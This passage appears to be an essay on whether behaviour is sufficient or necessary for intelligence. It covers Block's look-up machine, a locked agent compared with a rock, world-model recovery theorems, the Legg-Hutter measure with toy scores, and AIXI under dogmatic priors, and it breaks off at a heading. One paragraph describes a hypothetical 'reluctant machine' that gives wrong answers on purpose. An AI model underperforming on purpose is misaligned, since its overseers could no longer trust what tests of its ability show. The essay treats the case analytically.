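Suppose the typists use 26 letters and a space, and make 15,000 keystrokes in the hour, or 250 a minute. That gives $27^{15{,}000}$ possible strings, or about $10^{21{,}470}$, and a second hour of conversation would square that number. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the programmers can't ignore gibberish, because the interrogator might type some. Even the tree version would need about $10^{10{,}735}$ branches if the interrogator did half of the typing, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

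Nobody will ever build the machine because its list would be too long, so anything that can discuss whatever comes up for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. Sensible conversation is therefore very good evidence of rich inner workings. But Block's claim is about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible. If the machine did exist, the size of its list would be no reason to think it was intelligent.

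In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's machine fails this condition. A table for a long enough conversation would not fit in the universe, so a long enough test could establish from behaviour alone that a machine meets the condition. Scott Aaronson gave a similar argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

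This is a good defence of conversation as a test, but using it as a definition means accepting Block's main point, because a limit on storage is a condition on what is inside the machine. A compact machine and an enormous one could have the same policy for an hour, and only the compact one would count as intelligent. The proposal also doesn't help with silent systems. "Do nothing" fully describes both the rock's policy and the locked agent's, so nothing clever is needed to keep either policy short.

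Drew McDermott argued in 2014 that we can't dismiss out of hand the idea that the look-up table is intelligent. He imagined that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and that an automatic tool speeds it up by working out its answers in advance, until only a table is left. Compilers already do a little of this to ordinary programs. He concluded that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

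It is hard to say at which step the intelligence would disappear, but the tool does the work in advance. To fill in Aunt Bertha's reply to a question about grief, it has to run the model of Aunt Bertha on that question. If there is any thinking, it seems to happen then, and reading out the entry years later is more like playing a recording.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that a system relying on a table of memorised responses can only interpolate naively when it meets an input or a goal that the table leaves out. This would show in its behaviour, so a black-box account can already count it against the system. Block's list has no such gaps within the hour, so his machine would not show this fault in that time.

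### What Block concludes

Block concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He holds that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out but, in keeping with his view of the Martians, does not conclude that intelligence requires one particular inner process. He leaves open how many kinds of processing could produce it.

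Block suggests that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and solving problems, and says he wishes he could be more specific. He thinks he doesn't have to be, because if a definition of "life" implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a better one. That is fair, but it means his argument can't show that the locked agent is intelligent and the rock isn't. That would require something that counts in favour of intelligence, and Block has only described something that counts against it.

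Some readers will feel that Block has simply given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and holds his own. Jones seems to be a genius until we learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. We would then stop taking his results as a sign of intelligence, without feeling that we had changed the word's meaning. Like the unlucky poker player, though, Jones is a problem only for judging by results, because against a single grandmaster he would have nobody to copy and would lose.

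Block also considers what he would say if humans turned out to be look-up machines. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" He isn't sure of the answer, but he might have to admit that his machine is intelligent if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in humans. His position therefore depends on humans not being look-up machines, which seems a very safe assumption because no brain has room for $10^{10{,}735}$ branches.

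### Replies that keep to behaviour

Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how a system produces its performance. They write that memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence, but both are trivial for a machine and so don't appear to test its intelligence meaningfully, and that even chess is largely brute-force search. They propose testing machines in a much wider range of environments rather than looking inside them. A list of typed conversations would do badly on such a test, but a large enough table of actions would do well, and Legg and Hutter would have to call it highly intelligent. They can accept this without contradiction, but it does not answer Block's claim about thought and reason.

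In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If he is right, the example supports a kind of behaviourism. One limit of the typed version is that it can't discuss news that broke after the programmers finished, though Block replies that Robinson Crusoe couldn't discuss recent news either and was no less intelligent for it.

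Programmers can correct any fault that shows in the machine's behaviour, which is a problem for Ben-Yami's reply. If the machine says something no intelligent person would say, they can replace the entry. If it needs to look up from the keyboard and point at things, they can build a robot that does. Any fault that remained after every such correction would have to lie outside the machine's behaviour, for example in where its words came from.

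Coelho Mollo gives the most modest reply. He counts a system as intelligent if it often enough behaves in ways that are general, flexible, suited to its goals and responsive to its past experience. He accepts that Block's machine may be conceivable but says the laws of nature rule it out. He offers his criterion as a working tool and counts the machine among the odd cases it may get wrong. This seems reasonable for a scientist who studies crows or robots.

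Coelho Mollo also separates intelligence from *cognition*, which he defines by inner processes. On the mainstream view, these are computations on internal representations, whose meanings must not depend on another system's purposes. He leaves open whether every intelligent system is cognitive. He doesn't put it this way, but one could therefore say that Block's machine behaves intelligently but has no cognition, because its sentences get their meaning from the programmers. Since Block is concerned with thought and reason, he might accept this description and object only to the vocabulary. In the same terms, one could also say that the locked agent has plenty of cognition but no intelligent behaviour.

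### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

Another approach is to prove that anything that behaves well enough must contain a certain kind of structure. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's "model" could be a constant rule that assigns the same action to every state. By that standard, a rock in a suitable environment could be a model of that environment.

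Richens and colleagues prove something stronger. Their environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A *world model* is an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities. They assume that:

- the probabilities never change, and a suitable series of actions can lead from any state to any other;
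- the agent has at least two actions, sees the current state and does not choose at random;
- the agent receives a goal, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and can pursue sequences of such steps or either-or combinations of sequences;
- for every goal with at most $n$ steps in a sequence, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve.

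The number $n$ is the *depth* of the goals and $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines a world model. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate of it, then

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and at most about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001.

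In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever drops a token with probability 0.3, and the experimenter wants to find this probability. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can achieve by betting either that at most $r$ of the next ten pulls will drop a token or that more than $r$ will. The agent's first move commits it to one bet. When $r$ is 2, the chance of at most two tokens is 38%, so a good agent bets on more. When $r$ is 3, the chance of at most three tokens is 65%, so the agent switches. From the switch at 3, the experimenter can infer that the probability is around 3 in 10. The estimate becomes more precise with more pulls and less precise with a higher failure rate, because the agent may switch too early or too late. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces the whole model.

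Richens and colleagues also prove that the agent needs to look more than one step ahead. If it is optimal only for goals about the very next state, its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. But the method can work even when their assumptions fail. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models from trained agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

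The recovery procedure uses only the agent's policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise describes results of this kind as treating the agent as a mapping from tasks to policies and recovering the world model by querying that mapping at different inputs. The procedure works the same way however the answers are produced, so if programmers filled a table with the correct first move for every bet, the experimenter would recover 0.3 from the table too.

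Such a table could even be quite small. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. In the proof, the only intelligent step is the first move. After that, an agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time to make its pulls. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 pulls per bet, a table of first moves would have about 200,000 entries, which would fit easily on a phone. (A table for *every* goal would be a different matter, since Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.)

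The theorem therefore doesn't help distinguish Block's machine from a thinker. A table of correct bets contains a world model in the sense that someone could extract one from it, and whoever filled in the table must have had the information. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

The procedure recovers nothing from an agent that never acts. The experimenter can ask the locked agent about every value of $r$, and it will do nothing each time, so there is no switch to find. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a formula for turning an agent's choices into probabilities. If an agent never takes the first bet, the formula estimates the probability of every transition as 1, and it would give the same estimates for the rock. In an environment with twenty states, that would mean one pull of the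 lever leads with certainty to all twenty at once, which is impossible.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the locked agent fails at all of these goals, which makes its failure rate 1 and the bound on the error infinite. The agent may still have an accurate model of the lever in its memory. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate what an agent has learned, and that methods that examine its inner activations may succeed where theirs fails.

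It would be a mistake to fit a model to the silence anyway. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as competent. For the silent agent, that could be a model in which pressing buttons never earns a token. They therefore certify an agent's model only for transitions that the agent handles well, and their procedure checks the agent against the true probability, or a good estimate of it, before accepting the result. They make no claim about the other transitions, because bad performance could come from bad planning as easily as from a bad model.

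This shows that the theorem relies on knowing that the policy is good, as well as on the policy itself. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information this knowledge provides. Suppose an observer knows which states are rewarding but has no idea how the environment works. If there are $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning which policy is optimal gives this observer $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. The figure is the same for every policy, including the one that does nothing in every state. So if someone reliable told us that doing nothing was the best policy in some environment, we would learn as much about that environment as if they had named any other policy. Seeing a rock do nothing doesn't give us this information,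 because nobody chose the rock for its performance.

### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Scott Garrabrant asked other researchers this question in 2019. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists his post with several later attempts at an answer, and says that agent-like structure usually involves some kind of search. Roughly, a system with this structure has a model of the world and a goal, and it searches for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

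Garrabrant did not accept a giant look-up table as a counterexample to his conjecture, because the only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent might be to use something with agent-like architecture to find the right entries. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history or in whatever process brought it to our attention. Block's machine satisfies this version, since its programmers thought of every reply. Garrabrant and Block roughly agree that the intelligence behind the replies comes from the programmers, although Block would add that this is why the machine has none of its own.

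Allowing for causal history makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful to someone examining a sealed box. In the discussion of Garrabrant's question, one person mentioned the Sphex wasp, which does the same thing each time it meets the same stimulus. Evolution did the searching that produced this behaviour, and the wasp itself may not search at all. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like, but suspected that it couldn't get much beyond wasps without producing something that does its own searching.

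In 2024 researchers still had no precise statement to prove. Altair (2024) wrote in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that they had neither a theorem nor even a conjecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, describes "a pre-formal conjecture" that a system that behaves like an agent "probably" has the structure of one.

The theorems of 2025 and 2026 have made part of the question precise, mostly the part about information. Harwood and colleagues say that their approach sidesteps the agent's architecture. Nayebi does constrain what is inside an agent. He proves that if an agent does well on average at a suitable range of prediction tasks, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for different predictions. But Block's machine meets this condition by keeping the whole conversation so far, and it doesn't search for actions that lead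 to a goal. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish inner states that its goals never test. A silent agent is the clearest case of the problem, because it has no good performance from which to infer anything.

### Sufficient and necessary

Block's machine behaves well, so if it is unintelligent, good behaviour is not *sufficient* for intelligence. The inactive agent tests a different claim, that good behaviour is *necessary* for intelligence, which is false if the agent is intelligent while locked.

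One can accept either conclusion and reject the other. Block notes that Alan Turing was willing to settle for behaviour as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, so a clever agent that never acts does not count against Turing's view. Someone else might agree with Block that the look-up table is not intelligent and still refuse to call the locked agent intelligent, because they think intelligence requires both the right inner workings and some chance to use them.

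The defences also differ. Redefining intelligence as a capacity deals with the locked agent but not the table. The table's size is a good reason not to worry about meeting one, but this defence doesn't apply to the locked agent, which an engineer could make by adding one switch to an ordinary robot.

A black-box account has to handle both cases, and the locked agent may be the more serious problem. A look-up machine matches a person only until its list runs out, whereas the locked agent and the rock behave identically after every possible history.

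## What the Legg-Hutter measure says of an agent that does nothing

The locked agent and the rock have the same policy, so a measure that depends only on the policy must give them the same score. Legg and Hutter propose a formula for such a measure, and with it one can compare that score with the score of an agent that is only waiting. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a sum:

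$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after every possible history. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for $\mu$ on the *reference machine*, the universal computer whose programming language determines how simple each environment is taken to be.

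Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, and they favour simple ones because they think it is intelligent to expect simple patterns. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

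The limit on total reward keeps rewards from adding up to infinity. Researchers usually do this by shrinking later rewards by a fixed factor each turn. With a factor of 0.95, though, an agent will hardly plan more than twenty turns ahead, and Legg and Hutter object that some tasks always need more foresight than that. Under their limit, an environment can give all its reward after the first thousand turns, and an agent that does nothing until then loses no reward by waiting.

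No program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Hutter offer the measure as a definition of intelligence rather than a test.

### Waiting, locked and cut off

The sum includes environments that the agent will never meet, so an agent that has been inactive so far can still score very high for what it would do in them. Its score depends partly on what it is waiting for. Suppose an agent presses nothing until it has seen one particular run of forty colours, that the run has no pattern, and that only the first forty lights count. A program that shows exactly this run needs about forty bits to specify it, which gives the program a weight of about a trillionth in the sum. A program that picks colours at random will produce the run about once in a trillion tries. The agent's lead over the rock is therefore very roughly a trillionth. If the agent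 were waiting for forty reds instead, a very short program could make it act and the lead could be large, although the agent would be no better at learning.

An agent that is inactive under all inputs gets the same reward as the rock in every environment, so their scores are equal. The formula has no term for what would happen if a technician flipped the switch. The policy alone also gives no reason to score the locked agent but exclude the rock. Legg and Hutter say that their definition applies to systems that can receive and generate information with a view to achieving goals, and one could argue that this rules out the rock. But the outputs of the rock and the locked agent never vary, so only someone who looked inside could tell which of them receives information.

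An agent's score doesn't depend on what it would do after histories that its own choices rule out. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) treat two agents as equivalent if they differ only after histories that neither could ever reach. Suppose an agent would earn tokens for ever after a first press, but never makes that press. Its policy differs from the rock's, because it would press again after any history that contained a press. But it never reaches such a history, so it earns exactly as much as the rock in every environment. Someone with a black-box account could still call this agent more intelligent than a rock, but they would need a different measure to show it.

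The score of an agent cut off from its outputs depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose output was limited in mode and speed. They say this would have severely hindered him on conventional intelligence tests but was no reason to deny his intelligence. If the signals that leave the brain count as actions, then a paralysed body is only a feature of one environment. The sum also covers all the environments in which the same signals do something, so the paralysis does not lower the score. Slowness doesn't lower it either, because the agent and the environment take turns and the formula doesn't include the time between them. If the boundary includes a body that cannot move, the agent gets the same score as a rock.

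### A toy case with four environments

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only four environments, and in each the agent can act or rest on every turn. The agent earns nothing on the first turn, can earn 0.1 on each of the next ten, and earns nothing after that. Each environment shows a light of its own colour, but nobody tells the agent what the colours mean. The programs for the four environments are 0, 10, 110 and 111, so their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

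| When the environment pays | Weight | Agent that always rests | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn, whatever the agent does | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| When the agent acts | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| When the agent rests | 1/8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| When the agent does something different from last time | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **0.625** | **0.9375** |

The learner finds out by trial and error what each environment rewards. It makes one mistake in the second environment, one in the third and two in the fourth. The agent that always rests, which could be the locked agent or the rock, gets two thirds of the learner's score.

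Most of the rock's score comes from the environment that gives a reward every turn. Legg and Hutter describe a similar case, a very complex environment in which the reward is always as high as possible whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. They use it to separate complexity from difficulty. In their view, a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so an environment full of intricate patterns can still be easy if none of them affects the reward. The measure weights environments by complexity, not difficulty, so easy environments stay in the sum and the rock gets its reward from them.

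An agent that does nothing can also earn part of the available reward. In another of their environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting on that turn would. All the rewards halve each turn. An agent that rests for ever gets 3/16 of what it could get by repeatedly climbing and sliding. An agent that looks only at the next reward will also mostly stay at the bottom, so an agent that plans poorly can behave much like one that has no plans.

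Legg and Hutter expect an agent that acts at random to score lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. In the toy case, the rock scores lower than an agent that tosses a coin each turn, which can expect 0.75, because acting is given more weight than resting. On a reference machine that swapped the programs for acting and resting, the rock would also score 0.75.

### When rewards become punishments

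Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Each environment then has a mirror image, which gives the same observations but reverses the sign of every reward. In the toy case, we can add a bit to the front of each program, 0 for the original and 1 for the mirror image. This gives eight environments and makes every program one bit longer, which halves every weight.

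The resting agent now scores 0.3125 in the four originals and loses 0.3125 in their mirror images, so its total is exactly 0. The learner scores about 0.469 in the originals. In the mirror image of the environment that always gives a reward, every agent loses 1, which at a weight of 1/4 lowers the learner's score by 0.25. The learner can avoid most of the punishment in the other three mirror images. If it loses 0.1 in each before it works out what to stop doing, its score falls by another 0.025, to about 0.19. A perfect agent would score only 0.25, so the learner still gets more than three quarters of the maximum.

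Alexander and Hutter prove that this works in general. For any agent $\pi$, they define a mirror agent $\bar\pi$ that acts as $\pi$ would if it confused rewards with punishments. Their theorem is

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

It holds under these conditions:

- for every possible reward, the equal and opposite punishment is also possible;
- every environment in the sum is computable, and every agent's expected total reward in it exists and lies between −1 and 1;
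- on the reference machine, each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image.

The proof compares an agent with its mirror agent, which acts as the original would if rewards and punishments were swapped. The mirror agent loses in the mirror image of an environment whatever the original earns in the environment itself. The sum includes both environments with the same weight, so the mirror agent's total is the original's total with the sign changed. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror agent, because swapping rewards and punishments would not change what it does. Its score therefore equals its own negative, so it must be 0.

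The third condition matters most. Alexander and Hutter show that any reference machine can be made symmetric by adding a keyword to the front of each program, much like the extra bit in the toy case, as long as the encoding of histories meets a technical requirement. They credit Shane Legg and Joel Veness with using this trick in 2013. But they point out that on some asymmetric machines, a very simple environment gives every agent a reward of 1, so even the rock would have a positive score. Whether a rock scores zero therefore depends partly on how one chooses to set up the measure.

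Giving a score of 0 to an agent that does nothing seems sensible. Alexander and Hutter say that an agent which blindly repeats one action gets its rewards by luck, and that equal bad luck should cancel them. Alexander and colleagues later showed that if a measure of this kind gives 0 to every agent that would behave the same with rewards and punishments swapped, it must also give opposite scores to any agent and its mirror, which acts as the agent would after the swap. The argument uses a combined agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether the agent or its mirror will play. The combined agent behaves the same after a swap, so it must score 0. Its score is also the average of the other two, so those must be equal and opposite.

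Many other agents score zero, like the rock. Suppose an agent plays superb chess whenever it sees a chessboard, but ignores rewards. Some environments reward it for winning and their mirror images punish it just as much, so it also scores exactly 0. The measure is about pursuing given goals, which this agent doesn't do, but it would be a mistake to read its zero, or the locked agent's, as a lack of intelligence.

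### Getting everything wrong

An agent that reliably collects punishments has a negative score on the symmetric measure. Alexander and Hutter consider taking the absolute value, $|\Upsilon(\pi)|$, which would give it the same score as an agent that reliably collects rewards. They compare such an agent to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false IQ test. This is as hard as getting every answer right, and one might assume that the person meant to do it. They consider both scores equally valid, the ordinary one as a measure of performance and the absolute value as a measure of how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

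Taking the absolute value of the score makes some allowance for unusual motives. It helps Block's reluctant machine, which believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest, if the machine deliberately gives wrong answers, because a full sheet of wrong answers contains as much information as a full sheet of right ones. A blank sheet contains no information, and a machine that gives no answers scores 0 whether or not the absolute value is taken.

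### Why one environment is not enough

In the environment that rewards resting, the rock gets 1 and the learner only 0.9, so a tester who used only this environment would conclude that the rock was more intelligent. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that choosing a better environment wouldn't solve the problem for agents and environments that involve no chance. For any such environment and agent, there is a second agent that receives exactly the same total reward there while ignoring all its observations and rewards. The second agent repeats, in order, the actions that the first agent took in that environment.

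If intelligence were performance in one environment, every agent would be exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores its surroundings and follows a fixed list of actions. The second agent doesn't need to respond to its surroundings as long as it is never put in a different environment. For an agent whose best move is always to rest, the list contains only "rest", and a rock can follow it.

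A fixed list of actions cannot be the best choice in every environment if two environments call for different actions on the same turn. In the first version of the toy case, without mirror images, the best list alternates between acting and resting. It earns all the available reward in the first and fourth environments and half in the other two, for a score of 0.8125. The learner scores 0.9375 because it can respond to what happens. The gap is small because half the weight is on an environment where the agent's actions don't affect its reward. On the symmetric measure, every agent with a fixed list scores 0.

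Alexander and colleagues also prove that, under mild technical conditions, any measure that averages performance across environments is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to performance in a single environment. This does not contradict the lemma, which covers only environments without chance, because the single environment involves chance. It works as if a lottery at the start secretly decided which of the original environments the agent would face. A list of actions that suited one draw would fail on the next, so the single environment keeps the variety of the originals.

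### Whose goals count

The rock's perfect score for resting would count for much more if resting were its own goal, but the Legg-Hutter measure uses goals set by the environments and ignores the agent's own. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, instead define intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires. They want to separate intelligence from the ability to act in many different situations. They call AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, superintelligent with regard to its narrow goal of reaching winning positions on a board, because it is better at this than any human. A cat can act in far more situations, but it isn't superintelligent.

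They extend this to much simpler machines. In their view, a thermostat wants only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, so leaving the blinds open on a hot day would seem stupid only to someone who thinks it wants a comfortable room. They count even a machine with one narrow instruction as superintelligent if it carries out that instruction better than any human could.

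Some goals take no intelligence to achieve. An agent that wants only to do nothing can succeed in almost every environment without memory, planning or senses. It would easily outperform humans, who have to eat and sleep and who get bored. If intelligence meant success at one's own goals, a rock that wanted to behave like a rock would be superintelligent, which suggests that people mean something else by intelligence.

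Jebari and Lundborg can rule out the rock. They speak of *changing* the world, which a rock does not do, and they follow Dennett in attributing desires only where this helps to predict behaviour, which it does not for a rock. The locked agent is harder for them. If its switch counts as an instruction never to press, then it follows that instruction perfectly and gets full credit for something that requires no learning. One could give less credit for easy goals, using Legg and Hutter's idea that a problem is difficult only if its simplest good solution is complex. But "do nothing" is about as simple as a solution can be, so the locked agent would then get almost no credit, much like the rock.

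Their picture of agency fits the locked agent better than their definition of intelligence does. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, and argue that a desire must come from an earlier desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer. The locked agent might then be like a traveller with an excellent map and nowhere to go, and the technician who flips the switch would be supplying a destination. Most people would say the traveller knew the way all along, but a definition that measures only success at reaching destinations can't count that knowledge.

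Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay where it is, raised the same problem earlier. Dennett denies that the lectern is a believer, then describes what a real believer has to be like inside. A simple thermostat has a state that one could call the belief that the room is too cold, but if someone connected the same device to a water tank or a train, that state would be about water levels or speed. As the device gains eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other uses fit it. Such a system's inner state changes to suit new surroundings.

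The locked agent is like the improved thermostat in this respect. If the experimenter changed which colour went with which button, and the agent could see the results of someone else's presses, its memory would change accordingly. Nothing in the rock or the lectern would change. But Dennett's official test for having beliefs is whether attributing them reliably predicts much of a system's *behaviour*, and the locked agent's behaviour is as easy to predict as the lectern's. Dennett cares about behaviour because he thinks a system could hardly behave in such varied ways without inner structure. The locked agent has that structure without the varied behaviour, so his test counts against it even though it has what he takes varied behaviour to show.

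### Testing a subject that does nothing

A test based on the formula can use only a limited number of environments, each run for a limited time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) found in *Measuring universal intelligence* that drawing these environments at random by weight is not enough. They estimated that about sixteen of the simplest environments would carry roughly 95% of the total weight. With many reference machines, the draw would also be very likely to produce an environment that can't distinguish between any agents because it always gives the same observation and the same reward.

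They therefore require environments to be *reward-sensitive*. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must have at least two ways of continuing that lead to different total rewards within a set number of actions. The agent may get stuck for a while, but it can never reach a state where its actions can no longer affect its reward. In the original toy case, this rules out the environment that always gives reward. Dropping that environment and doubling the weights of the other three lowers the rock's score from 0.625 to 0.25, but the learner's only from 0.9375 to 0.875.

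The rock keeps the 0.25 because the environment that rewards resting is reward-sensitive. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also want environments to be balanced in expected score. If that means random pressing should earn zero on average, doing nothing can still earn a nonzero score. An environment that gives 0.1 for each rest and takes away 0.1 for each action is balanced in this sense, and the rock gets the maximum score in it. The tester therefore also needs the opposite environment, which rewards actions and penalizes rests.

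If a tester draws 100 environments at random, by weight, from the eight in the mirrored toy case, the rock's average is typically about 0.08 above or below zero because of sampling noise. That is uncomfortably close to the learner's true score of 0.19. The tester can remove this error by always using each environment together with its mirror image. The rock then scores exactly 0, however few pairs the tester uses.

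A finite test also makes it harder to recognise an agent that is inactive so far. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want rewards to depend on actions within a small number of turns, so that the test doesn't run for thousands of turns in an environment where actions make no difference to the rewards. That is reasonable for most subjects, but an agent that waits for its fortieth light will look like a rock in any test that stops after thirty. Legg and Hutter have a good answer to this kind of problem, which is to compare intelligence to randomness. A sequence of digits can pass every known test for randomness and still follow a hidden rule, and the right response is to look for better tests while keeping the same definition of "random". Similarly, a longer test with more varied lights might get the waiting agent to act. But no test of this kind could reveal the locked agent's ability, because even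 its exact value of $\Upsilon$ would be the same as the rock's.

A more basic difficulty with live subjects is that a test can stop if the subject does nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate their framework with a chimpanzee that has three buttons and sees a ball in one of three cells. The experimenter starts the game by giving it a free banana, and it gets another whenever it presses the button that matches the cell. The list of possible actions contains only the three buttons. If the chimpanzee presses none of them, it eats its free banana and the test stops, because the next step requires a press.

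The tester could add "no press within a minute" to the list of actions and give the chimpanzee a low score for earning little, or record no score at all. Recording no score seems better, since a chimpanzee may sit still because it hasn't understood the buttons, is frightened of the room or has had enough bananas, and a low score would treat all of these as a lack of intelligence.

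## How an ideal reasoner can come to do nothing

A chimpanzee frightened of the buttons earns nothing, however clever it is. Something similar can happen to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of maximal intelligence. AIXI starts with a *prior*, which assigns a weight to every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs on its reference machine. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted them best. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments by weight.

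No computer can run AIXI exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter measure. This follows almost directly from the definitions. An agent's score is its expected reward in the weighted mixture of environments, and AIXI maximises this quantity, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how badly AIXI can perform with an unlucky choice of machine.

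### A fear that resting never corrects

Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer could carry out, including "always rest", some prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects at least a minimum reward from doing so. They call this a *dogmatic prior* because it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology to avoid expected punishment.

The proof starts from an ordinary mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds a feared environment, $\nu$. While the agent rests, $\nu$ gives each light and token exactly the same probability as $\xi$ does. Once the agent presses anything, $\nu$ pays nothing for ever. The new mixture is

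$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every environment keeps some weight, so this is still a legitimate prior for AIXI. Once the agent has observed something, the weights come to $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards and scale the total, so that full reward on every turn is worth 1 and no reward is worth 0.

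Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and that resting promises 0.2:

| | Weight | Worth of resting | Worth of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared environment | 0.909 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.091 | 0.2 | at most 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.2** | **at most 0.091** |

Pressing would be worth no more than 0.091, even if life after the first press were perfect under the ordinary mixture. Resting is therefore the only best action whenever it is worth more than 0.1.

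Bayes' rule moves weight between two hypotheses only when they give different probabilities to what happens. While the agent rests, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so the feared environment's weight is still 0.909 after a million lights, as it was after the first. The agent still learns about the lights, but not about the buttons. If the colours alternate, for example, it soon expects them to alternate, because the predictions that $\nu$ and $\xi$ share improve.

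A system that only predicts, such as a weather forecaster, doesn't have this problem, because it sees the outcome whatever it predicted. Changing its reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for trained predictors, with constants that depend only on the two machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no such guarantee.

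*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) tests a dogmatic prior in a small program that approximates this kind of agent. The program controlled a figure in a maze, and its prior made it nearly certain that the squares next to the starting corner were traps. Under that prior, moving would almost certainly lose 5 points a turn for ever, while waiting would lose only 1 point a turn. The figure stayed in the corner for the whole simulation, although the maze contained no traps.

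### When the agent would press

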